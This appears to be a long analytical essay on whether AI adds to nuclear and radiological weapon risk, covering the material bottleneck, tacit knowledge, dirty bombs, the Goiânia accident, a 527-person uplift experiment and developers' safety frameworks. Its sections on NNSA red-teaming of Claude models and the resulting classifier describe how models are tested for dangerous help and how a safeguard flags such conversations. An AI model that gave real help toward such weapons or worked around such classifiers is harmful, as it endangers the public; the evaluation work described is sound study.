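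Bunn repeated the point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He said that building a weapon is not easy but is "not as hard as we would like". Making the material is far harder, and he thinks it is beyond any plausible terrorist group. More than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into producing material rather than designing and making the bomb.

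That share is a little misleading, because even a tenth of the Manhattan Project was enormous. Los Alamos, the new design laboratory, ended up needing several thousand people, though many of the project's physicists had expected the bomb itself to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the work there would be too easy.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi use this history to argue that building weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge (*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, 1995). Explicit knowledge, by their definition, is information that people can put into "words or symbols" and copy impersonally (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge, by contrast, passes mainly between people who work together, and it disappears if they retire without training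 successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting those skills die out.

Their strongest evidence comes from countries that had the explicit knowledge and still struggled. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of that time was spent producing plutonium, so the delay was not due only to the difficulty of building the bomb. Britain took even longer to make its copy, although British scientists had worked on the original.

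Pakistan may be a better test because, according to press accounts that Dennis cites, China gave it a weapon blueprint in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If those accounts are right, Pakistan had everything that is scarce according to the bottleneck argument, yet Dennis believes the gift hardly sped up its programme. Its engineers still had to learn for themselves what the Chinese designers already knew.

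The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to the secrets of Los Alamos, yet its first two weapons failed. One did not knock down the tower on which it stood. The designers were deliberately trying something new, however, so their failure is weaker evidence of how hard it is to copy a proven weapon. In 1964, the same laboratory began the experiment in which novices succeeded in designing a weapon on paper.

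None of these cases involves the crude weapon that worries Bunn and Wier. A government wants weapons that are safe to store, reliable and deliverable, whereas a terrorist group might be satisfied with one that probably works. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this difference, writing in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that nothing in their research rules out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Bunn and Wier describe what an exceptional group might manage, while MacKenzie and Spinardi describe what most organisations find difficult.

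Levi's point that attackers must succeed at every step applies to organisation as well as engineering. A secret project can go wrong through quarrels, bad management, an informer or bad luck. Al-Qaeda's scattered projects and Asahara's deadline support his point, as does Iraq's programme, in which capable scientists worked for years on methods that were not working.

### What the dispute means for AI

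If Bunn and Wier are right, AI would do little to help the most dangerous groups, because a highly capable group with nuclear material would already have a fair chance of building a bomb. The main concern would be weaker groups that AI might make that capable, and the sensible priority would be to guard the material. Many who call material the bottleneck rely on Bunn and Wier's view, including Case Lackner and Kara, who cite them.

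Others also conclude that AI adds little risk, but they reason that building a weapon depends on skills nobody can write down, which a chatbot that produces text cannot supply. If they are right, most groups would have a low chance of building a weapon even with the material, so AI could raise that chance much more if it ever learned to teach such skills. People who hold this view therefore have to keep checking what AI can do, while those who agree with Bunn and Wier that the knowledge is already available to capable people have less reason to.

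There is some historical evidence that tacit knowledge can become easier to share. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor, even though he and his colleagues had published many papers about it. Companies now sell accelerators to factories. Dennis uses this example to show that manufacturers gradually build skill into standard equipment. But nuclear weapons lack the thousands of legitimate users who shared their experience with accelerators and paid for improvements. Most of what weapons designers have learned is secret or was never written down, so an AI system trained on public text has had little chance to learn it.

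The weapons laboratories have tried to put their expertise into software. By the mid-1990s, an American program for simulating nuclear explosions could run to a million lines. Designers interviewed by Mackenzie and Spinardi insisted that human judgement was still essential, and that only a few dozen Americans had enough experience to provide it. Designers have an interest in believing themselves irreplaceable, but their testimony is still good evidence about the software of 1995. It is much weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because the earlier programs could not hold a conversation or suggest why something had gone wrong.

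Levi's argument suggests that AI would help with some problems more than others. AI agents can keep a schedule, compare plans and check calculations, which might reduce ordinary mistakes, but they cannot make conspirators trust one another. A group that records its plans in a commercial AI system also gives the authorities another chance to find it. A government can run its own AI systems in private, so it faces less of that risk and would probably find the administrative help more useful. Dennis describes the lack of tacit knowledge as a "show slower" rather than a show stopper for states that have money, time and determination. If so, AI is most likely to matter by shortening the delay, which would leave other governments less time to respond.

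### What so few cases can show

None of the four efforts is known to have reached the point of building a weapon.

| Case | Weapons-usable material | Other main weakness | What halted or interrupted the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | None known | Few or no nuclear specialists | A turn to chemical weapons, then arrests |
| Al-Qaeda | None known | Little expertise and too many projects | Loss of its Afghan bases in 2001 |
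| Libya | A tiny amount of separated plutonium | Too few skilled staff | A political decision in 2003 |
| Iraq | A few grams of its own, plus inspected reactor fuel | Poor oversight and unsuccessful methods | The 1991 war and inspections |

The sample is especially small for non-state groups. Two serious groups tried to get material, and both failed. By the 5% standard used for smuggling cases, two failures out of two are compatible with any chance of success up to about 78%. The two groups provide no direct evidence about whether such a group could build a weapon, because neither obtained the material to try. Al-Qaeda's documents suggest that it would have failed, but it might have hired better people if it had obtained material.

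The state cases are better documented, partly because Libya opened its programme to inspectors and Iraq lost a war. Those circumstances are unusual, and governments that succeeded had strong reasons to hide how they overcame the same difficulties. North Korea built a weapon despite being poor and isolated. Anyone who studied only Libya and Iraq would overestimate how often bad management stops a determined state from building a weapon.

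Zaitseva raised the case of a group that obtained material and then failed to build a weapon. Such a case would be the most informative because it would show that lack of skill can stop a group that already has material, but the outside world might never learn of it.

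## Radioactive sources: a weaker barrier and a smaller harm

The argument that scarce material limits the value of knowledge is weaker for radioactive sources, which are in commercial use almost everywhere. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, manufacturers to sterilise products and geologists to look for oil. By contrast, the National Academies committee counts only 22 countries that hold weapons-usable material. The committee also thinks the number of groups that might want a nuclear or radiological weapon is probably growing.

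### Lost, stolen and abandoned

States report roughly 180 incidents to the ITDB in a typical year, many of them involving lost or stolen sources. Most of the missing items came from industry, medicine or laboratories that analyse materials, according to Physics Today. Nuclear Engineering International counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025, about 22 a year. Its figures imply that the material from well over 200 of those thefts is still missing.

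The number of thefts is a poor measure of danger because it counts a gauge with a weak source the same as a powerful medical source. Where investigators could establish a motive for the thefts, it was mainly money.

Some sources go missing without being stolen. Disposing of a strong source can be expensive, and many countries may have nowhere to put one, so an owner may keep a source that is no longer useful. Specialists call a source outside official control an "orphan source". Some of these sources end up in scrap metal, and recyclers unknowingly melt them into new goods.

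### What auditors found in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian use of radioactive materials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found weaknesses in the NRC's licensing several times. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (GAO, 2024) reports that the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO made to it between 2012 and 2024. GAO wanted the NRC to apply central tracking and stronger licence checks to more materials, and to consider economic damage in setting security rules. The other agencies in the audit had carried out almost all of their recommendations.

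The NRC made some changes. After a 2016 GAO audit, its working groups reviewed its licensing guidance and contributed to a wider re-evaluation of source security, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The commissioners voted against proceeding with a draft rule that would have adopted some of GAO's recommendations, and by June 2024 nearly all work on those recommendations had stopped. The NRC also reminded licence holders of the existing requirements. It says it "respectfully disagrees" with GAO about the need for more security measures because it considers the present rules adequate.

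A bill that would impose GAO's main recommendations has not advanced since it was introduced in February 2025. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, says that the commission had not carried out any priority recommendation since May 2025. The same letter says the NRC had implemented every recommendation GAO made to it five years earlier, so the commission disagrees with GAO on this subject rather than ignoring its recommendations in general.

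Much of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its rules on deaths and certain health effects. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which helps protect radioactive material in the United States and abroad, also gives great weight to economic damage. A dirty bomb that killed nobody but closed a business district for years would do little harm by the NRC's measure but a great deal by the NNSA's.

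Governments can also reduce the supply of radioactive material by replacing the machines that use it. Many hospitals now treat cancer with linear accelerators, which produce radiation from electricity and contain no radioactive source. Coleman, Formenti and Pomper (2017) write in *How Better Cancer Treatment Can Also Mean Better Nuclear Security* that accelerators have replaced nearly all the older cobalt machines in North America. Poorer countries still depend on cobalt because it is cheaper and less affected by an unreliable electricity supply. More than 70% of cancer deaths occur in developing countries, so removing cobalt machines there without replacing them would lead to more deaths. Governments are still removing individual sources. In August 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced that it and a US defence agency had removed a high-risk source from Guatemala.

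### Goiânia, 1987

The best public evidence of the harm a strong source can do comes from an accident in Goiânia, a city in central Brazil. The IAEA's 1988 article *Radiation sources* summarises the investigation. A private clinic had left a radiotherapy machine behind when it moved. In September 1987 two people took part of it for scrap without knowing what it was, and the radioactive caesium inside escaped. The caesium glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives of a junkyard owner came to see it, and several families received fragments.

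People fell ill within days, but about two weeks passed before a doctor recognised the symptoms of radiation exposure. Twenty people went into hospital, and four died. Health workers screened some 112,000 people in a stadium and found that 249 were contaminated.

The authorities evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven houses. More than 700 workers took part in the response, which lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, over 275 lorry loads. The IAEA attributes that volume to the very strict limits that officials set under political and public pressure. The limits ruled out levels of contamination that specialists would have accepted after weighing costs against benefits, so a good part of the expense came from fear of radiation.

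Such accidents are rare. The IAEA lists 17 fatal radiation accidents around the world from 1945 to 1987, with 59 deaths, about half of them among workers at Chernobyl. (The list leaves out medical errors with patients and exposures beyond the Chernobyl site.)

The Goiânia accident is an imperfect guide to an attack. People there handled the caesium for days because they did not know it was dangerous, whereas an explosion would alert everyone at once. A source that an attacker hid in a public place might resemble Goiânia more closely, since it could go unnoticed for some time.

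### Contamination, cost and fear

RAND's *ISIS and Dirty Bombs* (2016), an expert commentary, cites calculations that the contamination from a dirty bomb would be unlikely to kill or injure anyone. The direct medical effect would be a higher long-term risk of cancer. The explosives could still kill people, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs* says that total casualties might not be much higher than from an ordinary bomb.

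The economic damage could be far greater. RAND's commentary estimates that an attack in a major city would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, because the authorities would close the worst-affected areas and some people would avoid any place with detectable radiation. HSToday, summarising another GAO report, gives a range from millions to billions for an accidental release or a dirty bomb. The estimates vary by a factor of thousands, partly because the cost depends on where the contamination falls and how clean the public insists the area must be.

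A badly planned evacuation after a dirty bomb could kill more people than the radiation. RAND's commentary cites Japanese studies that attribute up to 1,600 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the evacuation after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. More than 100,000 people left their homes in that evacuation, and a dirty bomb would probably displace far fewer.

### Why has it hardly ever happened?

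Nobody has ever detonated a dirty bomb in an attack. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed a database of incidents from 1990 to 2020 in which non-state groups or individuals used such weapons, or planned or threatened to. Radiological material featured in 57 incidents, which caused 50 injuries and no deaths. Chemical agents featured in 434, which killed 965 people. The database excludes crimes with no ideological motive and attacks by governments, such as the poisonings with radioactive substances that the National Academies committee attributes to Russian operatives.

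So many radioactive sources go missing that scarcity of material can't be the whole explanation. The most revealing case is Mosul, the Iraqi city that the Islamic State captured in 2014 and held for more than three years. The city contained a radioactive source for cancer treatment, but the group never used the source. The Independent reported that the group was "either unaware or unable" to do so.

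If the Islamic State didn't know what it had, a chatbot might have supplied the missing information. A chatbot would have helped much less if the group's members knew but lacked the practical means to use the material or feared for their own lives. Coleman and colleagues describe the group as having almost stumbled on the material, which suggests ignorance. The group may also have known what it had but not been interested, since it already had weapons that killed people reliably.

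Lack of interest would also explain much of the wider record. Iraq's government tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and dropped the idea because the radiation was too weak. Pandora Report's *Dirty Bombs* points out that the health effects would mostly appear months or years later, which would not suit a group that wants visible casualties. Fear of retaliation may also deter some groups, but the National Academies committee warns that others welcome retaliation, including the Islamic State and American "accelerationists", extremists who hope to bring on a wider conflict.

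A weapon that is troublesome to make and unlikely to kill many people would not appeal to most terrorists, so Pandora Report seems too pessimistic in concluding that the lack of attacks "cannot be explained". It is harder to explain why no group that mainly wanted disruption has succeeded. A few have shown interest, and Chechen rebels planted a radiological device in 1995 but did not detonate it.

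### What AI could add

As the earlier arithmetic showed, help with the other steps adds more risk when material is easier to get. AI help might therefore matter more for a dirty bomb than for a nuclear weapon, if a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

The evidence for that is thin. The idea of a dirty bomb has been familiar for decades and often appears in the news, so a chatbot that mentioned it would add little information. Accurate answers might even discourage some users. A group that hoped for thousands of deaths would learn that a dirty bomb is very unlikely to cause them, although one that wanted panic and expense might find the idea more attractive.

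States have their own experts, so they would need help from AI least. *Iran developing plans for possible dirty bomb or chemical attack in DC* (Lillis, Cohen and colleagues, November 2026) reported that, according to US officials, Iran was working on options for an attack in Washington but posed no credible imminent threat. If the officials are right, the obstacle is a political decision, which a better chatbot would do little to change.

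AI could also increase the harm after an attack. The National Academies committee expects false information, "enhanced by AI", to make it much harder for local officials to communicate with the public after a nuclear attack. The problem could be just as serious after a dirty bomb, because fear causes so much of the damage. In Goiânia, more than 99% of the people screened by health workers had no contamination. Convincing fake maps or measurements could send many more people to hospitals and keep people out of safe districts for longer. An attacker could spread these without any help with physics, and so could someone unconnected to the attack. But the committee also thinks AI could improve the scanning of cargo for radioactive material.

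### Severe by which standard?

AI developers have to decide how much harm justifies special precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI uses both documents and acknowledges that their definitions may differ.

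| Event | Deaths | Economic damage | 2025 threshold | 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia accident | 4 | Months of work for over 700 people | Below | Below on deaths, probably below on cost |
| Dirty bomb in a major city, as RAND describes it | Few or none from radiation | Billions or tens of billions of dollars | Below | Above, because of the cost |
| Nuclear explosion in a city | Tens of thousands or more | Probably hundreds of billions of dollars or more | Above | Above |

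A dirty bomb could easily qualify as severe harm under the 2026 definition, which has a $1 billion threshold, but under the 2025 definition it is a serious crime that falls short of severe harm. An attack that cost $20 billion would be twenty times the 2026 threshold but only a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of the 2025 definition's "hundreds of billions."

Both thresholds measure the size of an event but not its likelihood, and the two kinds of weapon differ most in likelihood. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt at a nuclear explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that success would kill 100,000 people and cost $1 trillion. Suppose also that an attempt at a dirty bomb has a 5% chance of success, and that success would kill four people and cost $20 billion.

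| Invented case | Expected deaths per attempt | Expected cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10 | $100 million |
| Dirty bomb | 0.2 | $1 billion |

If AI doubled both chances of success, the nuclear attempt would account for 50 times as many of the added expected deaths as the dirty bomb, but the dirty bomb would account for ten times as much of the added expected cost. A developer that cares mainly about deaths should therefore worry more about nuclear weapons, even though the material for them is scarce. One that gives economic damage equal weight, as the NNSA does, has good reason to worry about dirty bombs as well.

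Radiation from a dirty bomb would probably not kill 50 people, but a chaotic evacuation might. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether deaths caused by the response would count toward its limit of 50 deaths.

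## Tests of AI models on nuclear and radiological knowledge

A harm threshold is useful only if the developer can tell whether its model makes the harm more likely. This is unusually hard for nuclear weapons because many of the people best able to judge a model's answers work for governments and are not allowed to discuss what they know, and because nobody can let volunteers try out the advice.

Perhaps for these reasons, most research on AI and weapons has dealt with biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of which were only or mainly about biological weapons. The other, a 2024 trial with 30 experts by the AI developer Anthropic, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together and found no significant uplift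 from Claude 3, Anthropic's model at the time.

### A year of secret testing

Anthropic later turned to the NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal and protects radioactive material. For a year, NNSA staff "red teamed" Claude models in a secure environment by playing the part of people trying to get dangerous help. Anthropic describes the arrangement publicly but gives no results.

After the year of testing, the two organisations began to build a safeguard together. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had found something that worried them, or had found nothing and wanted to be ready for stronger models.

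Even a published finding that Claude gave no useful help would be hard to interpret. Claude might never have seen the relevant information in training, in which case readers could infer little from the result about how thorough the testers had been or how the next model would do. It is also not very reassuring that companies train their models without access to nuclear secrets, because the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design without such access. AI models are now capable at physics too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before their release.

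### The NNSA classifier

The safeguard is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for a private company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, because the company could not share users' conversations with the government and the NNSA could not share classified material.

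In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These three figures reveal roughly what the test set looked like. If s is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

0.948 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 0.962,

so s is about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use.

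That difference matters because the number of false alarms depends on the number of harmless conversations. Suppose the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless. By the rule of three used earlier for smuggling cases, no false alarms in 80 tries is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. If the rate were only 1%, and users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects for every ten worrying ones, the classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten worrying conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

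The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly classed them as harmless. This approach seems sensible, since frequent errors are acceptable in a first check that uses little computing power if a more careful check follows.

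Anthropic says the classifier also works on real threats, but its example comes from its own staff, who were testing Claude with deliberately alarming prompts. They did not know the classifier was running, and it caught them. This was a fair blind test of whether the classifier recognises prompts written by professional testers. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

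The 94.8% figure therefore measures how well the classifier's results match the NNSA's list on clear examples. It is useful evidence about a safeguard, but it does not show how much Claude's answers would have helped anyone. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar.

### An experiment with 527 people

Gupta and colleagues, who work for Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tried to measure directly how much an AI model helps people plan an attack. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training and asked each to write a plan for a fictional attacker. Some could use an unnamed AI model that its developer had not yet released, while others had only the internet and an ordinary search engine. The experiment covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, with separate participants for each.

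The radiological scenario ran from getting the material to using it, with the aim of causing at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining weapons-usable material and moving it across a border, but not planning how to build a device. Gupta and colleagues considered illicit acquisition and smuggling the main risk from people without expertise, so their nuclear results are directly relevant to the argument about material.

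| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not return |
| Model from the start | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not return |
| Internet, then model | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised the plan with the model |

In this design, comparing plans written with and without the model shows whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing revised plans with the same people's first attempts shows whether AI improves an existing plan, but no group came back for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement might have come from four more hours of work.

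Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. Technical experts rated each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Specialists in terrorism and organised crime judged whether the attacker could manage the practical side and whether the authorities would intervene. For each step, the experts had to assume that all the earlier steps had worked, as in the simple multiplication of chances described earlier. They also estimated each plan's overall chance of success.

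Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale (ten percentage points for a chance of success). The improvement had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. They also compared the overall chances of success with the record of real cases.

| | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
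| Material uplift | Yes, slightly above the threshold | No |
| Share with instruction that experts rated as expert-level | 68% | 26% |
| Average chance of success with the model's help | 23% (using the weapon) | 8% (delivering the material) |
| Threshold based on past cases | 7% | 17% |

(The chances of success in the table come from whichever panel of experts was more pessimistic.)

The model passed the researchers' 10% threshold for expert-level instruction in all four fields and scored highest, at 69%, on chemical weapons. But only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can evidently explain a subject as well as a university teacher without helping a novice much more than a search engine does, so a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of uplift.

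### Radiological help

The radiological result is the best experimental evidence so far that AI might help someone plan an attack with radioactive material. The previous section found little sign that a lack of knowledge has prevented dirty bombs. This experiment doesn't settle whether it has, since people who want to carry out such an attack may be rare however good the advice available to them. It does suggest that a novice who wanted to try could write a better plan with AI. The gain was clearest in the technical quality of plans that participants wrote with the model from the start.

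The size of the improvement is uncertain. The experts gave the assisted plans an average chance of about 21% of causing mass casualties. None of the 42 real radiological plots in the database the researchers used for comparison caused 100 casualties, which would be extremely unlikely if each had had a 21% chance of doing so. Real plotters may have been less able than the students and other volunteers in the study, but the experts may also have been too generous. They were told not to mark a plan down for being brief if they were fairly sure the writer could have filled in the details.

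An expert who judges plans too generously would be less of a problem when comparing plans written with and without AI, because the same generosity would apply to both. It is a serious problem for the comparison with past cases, which includes only plans written with AI, because a plan could pass even if the model had contributed nothing.

The developer then trained the model further to resist this kind of use and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, though they give no figures for this second round. Because the second round tested the model with safeguards in place, it shows that the safeguards worked under the test conditions, but the underlying knowledge may well have remained in the model.

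### No nuclear uplift, by a demanding standard

The nuclear result supports the view that material is the bottleneck, but less strongly than the word "no" in the table suggests.

One reason is that a gain had to reach ten percentage points to count as material uplift. Technical experts put the average chance of delivering nuclear material at 8% for plans written with the model from the start and 9% for revised plans. Plans written without AI could not have scored ten points lower than that, so the experiment could not have found material uplift on this measure, however much the model had helped. Even a doubling of the chance from 4% to 8% would not have counted.

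A gain of four percentage points would be very large by the standards of nuclear risk. In the earlier invented example, a group that acquires material has a 20% chance of building a device and a 50% chance of using it. Adding four points to the chance of acquisition would raise the overall risk from 1 in 10,000 to 41 in 10,000. The ten-point rule makes more sense for weapons that novices already have a fair chance of using.

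Other measures, including the accuracy and completeness of each step, could have shown a gain but did not, which is evidence against a large effect. The experiment could still have missed a modest effect, because the researchers compared only 46 nuclear plans written with AI from the start with 89 written without it. They also used a stricter threshold for significance, because some differences among many comparisons will look significant by chance. Assuming about 20 comparisons, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI lifted a typical plan from the middle of the unassisted group to about its top quarter.

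The ratings are also hard to believe. An 8% chance would mean that about one in twelve people with almost no training could obtain and smuggle weapons-usable material if they followed their plans, but serious, well-funded groups have tried and failed. The experts had few real cases to guide them, and people tend to be bad at estimating very small chances.

The 17% threshold has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues took it from a database of 23 known thefts or transfers of the most dangerous nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, which leaves four apparent successes, or 17%. But everyone in the database had already obtained the material, so the figure leaves out failed attempts to get it, which would lower the percentage. It also leaves out undiscovered thefts, which would raise it. The figure is a reasonable use of scarce data, but it does not measure the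 chance that an attempt to acquire the material will succeed.

### Who was missing from the experiment

Gupta and colleagues left out people with medium or high skill. They argue that these people could plan an attack without AI, and that developers' policies are mostly about whether a model creates new threats. Excluding them is sensible for a radiological weapon, but it leaves a large gap for nuclear weapons, because the specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected technically strong states to gain the most from AI, and no experiment with students can test that.

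The meaning of "uplift" also depends on the comparison group. Participants without the model had a search engine, so the experiment measured what AI adds when no other chatbot is available. In 2026, a person who could not use one company's model would probably use another's. The result is therefore a better estimate of the effect of AI in general than of the effect of releasing one more model.

The most basic limit is that nobody carried out any of the plans. Gupta and colleagues call this an "irreducible property" of such research, and they are right that there is no acceptable alternative. A written plan that involves finding a seller can't show whether the seller exists, is honest or works for the police. In the smuggling cases described earlier, these facts often decided the outcome.

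The NNSA's staff could judge whether Claude's answers about weapons were correct, but their test was secret, so the public cannot see their verdict. Gupta and colleagues published their verdict on acquisition, but they based it, and their estimates of how much the model changed the chance of success, on what experts imagined would happen. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to get the model to do more.

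### What developers have promised to test

Safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The largest developers now disagree about whether these frameworks should cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Developer | Place of nuclear and radiological weapons | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | A subject for research, without a capability threshold | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model shows the capability |
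| OpenAI, 2026 framework | Part of the definition of CBRN risk, but absent from the two higher tiers of capability | More research, and talks with national security specialists |
| Google, April 2026 | Included with chemical and biological weapons in one category | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Absent from the chemical and biological thresholds | A separate classifier and specialist staff |

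In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved its strictest treatment for risks that met five criteria. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not include nuclear and radiological weapons among these risks. It didn't say which criterion they failed, but it was most likely measurability, because OpenAI listed them among the subjects that needed more work before anyone could test for them rigorously. Its definition of the danger went beyond weapon design to include help with gaining access to a nuclear weapon.

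In 2026 OpenAI explained more fully why its safeguards are mainly against biological and chemical weapons. It said that making a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise, much of it classified, and that physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, also stand in the way. It added that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

These are good reasons to treat nuclear explosives differently, but OpenAI also applies them to radiological weapons, where they are much weaker because the material is easier to get. A dirty bomb could cause severe harm under OpenAI's 2026 definition. Yet a model that gave a novice substantial help with one would not meet the definition of either higher tier, because those definitions mention only biological and chemical threats and, in one case, unspecified "novel" ones. The only published experiment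 to separate the four kinds of weapon found meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. A model reaches the critical level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on likelihood as well as size, so this threshold already accounts for the scarcity of nuclear material. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, which seems to suit a dirty bomb. But Google doesn't set separate levels for each kind of weapon, so a model could reach the critical level because of biology alone. The inclusion of nuclear weapons in the category also doesn't show how thoroughly Google tests for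 nuclear risks.

Gupta and colleagues compared several companies' policies and found that Amazon's framework also covers all four. They found it was the only one to set its threshold at a model helping people reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon, rather than merely giving good instructions.

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times this year. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In a February post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described its stricter safeguards as mainly a response to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the policy's recent changes.

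The thresholds appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports Anthropic's tests of those models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The *System Card* has about fifteen pages on chemical and biological tests and no section on nuclear or radiological ones.

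The November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seem to continue this approach. Anthropic's announcement mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses biological threats in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the new system card, and agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but the review has no section on nuclear threats. It concentrates on changes since earlier cards, so the omission is only weak evidence about what Anthropic tested.

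Anthropic said it was continuing its evaluations with the NNSA, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 the company was hiring analysts to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological misuse. It may think that a classifier and secret testing are a better response than a published threshold, given how little it could publish. The drawback is that no stated level of nuclear capability would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons in some detail and disagree with it, as Mowshowitz sometimes does, but for nuclear weapons they have to trust the company and the NNSA.

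## Could the material barrier weaken?

The value of a model's advice depends partly on how hard it is to get weapons-usable material. That difficulty can change even if AI doesn't, because governments can produce more material or get rid of it, and a war can stop inspectors from checking it. AI might also weaken the barrier by helping thieves get past security or helping a government hide a nuclear programme.

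### Fewer countries, less cooperation

The material barrier is much stronger in one respect than it was at the end of the Cold War, because fewer countries have material to steal. More than fifty had weapons-usable material in the early 1990s, and the National Academies committee now counts 22. Many of the countries that gave up their material had used highly enriched uranium only in research reactors. They switched to low-enriched fuel or shut the reactors down, and sent the old fuel back to the country that had supplied it, usually the United States or Russia. Removing material protects against theft more lastingly than guarding it, since guards must be paid every year and may take bribes.

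The world still has well over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Russia and the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea are producing more. The American programmes that helped Russia protect its material grew quickly in the 1990s, but Russia ended most of the joint work at the end of 2014. Russian security may have stayed good since then, but outsiders have much less evidence about it.

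### Iran's unverified uranium

In Iran, outsiders lost track of a large stock of nuclear material within days. The owner, not the IAEA, is responsible for guarding nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure it, seal it and return to check that none is missing. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not been able to check Iran's since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025.

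The IAEA estimates that Iran had almost 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began.

| Enrichment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
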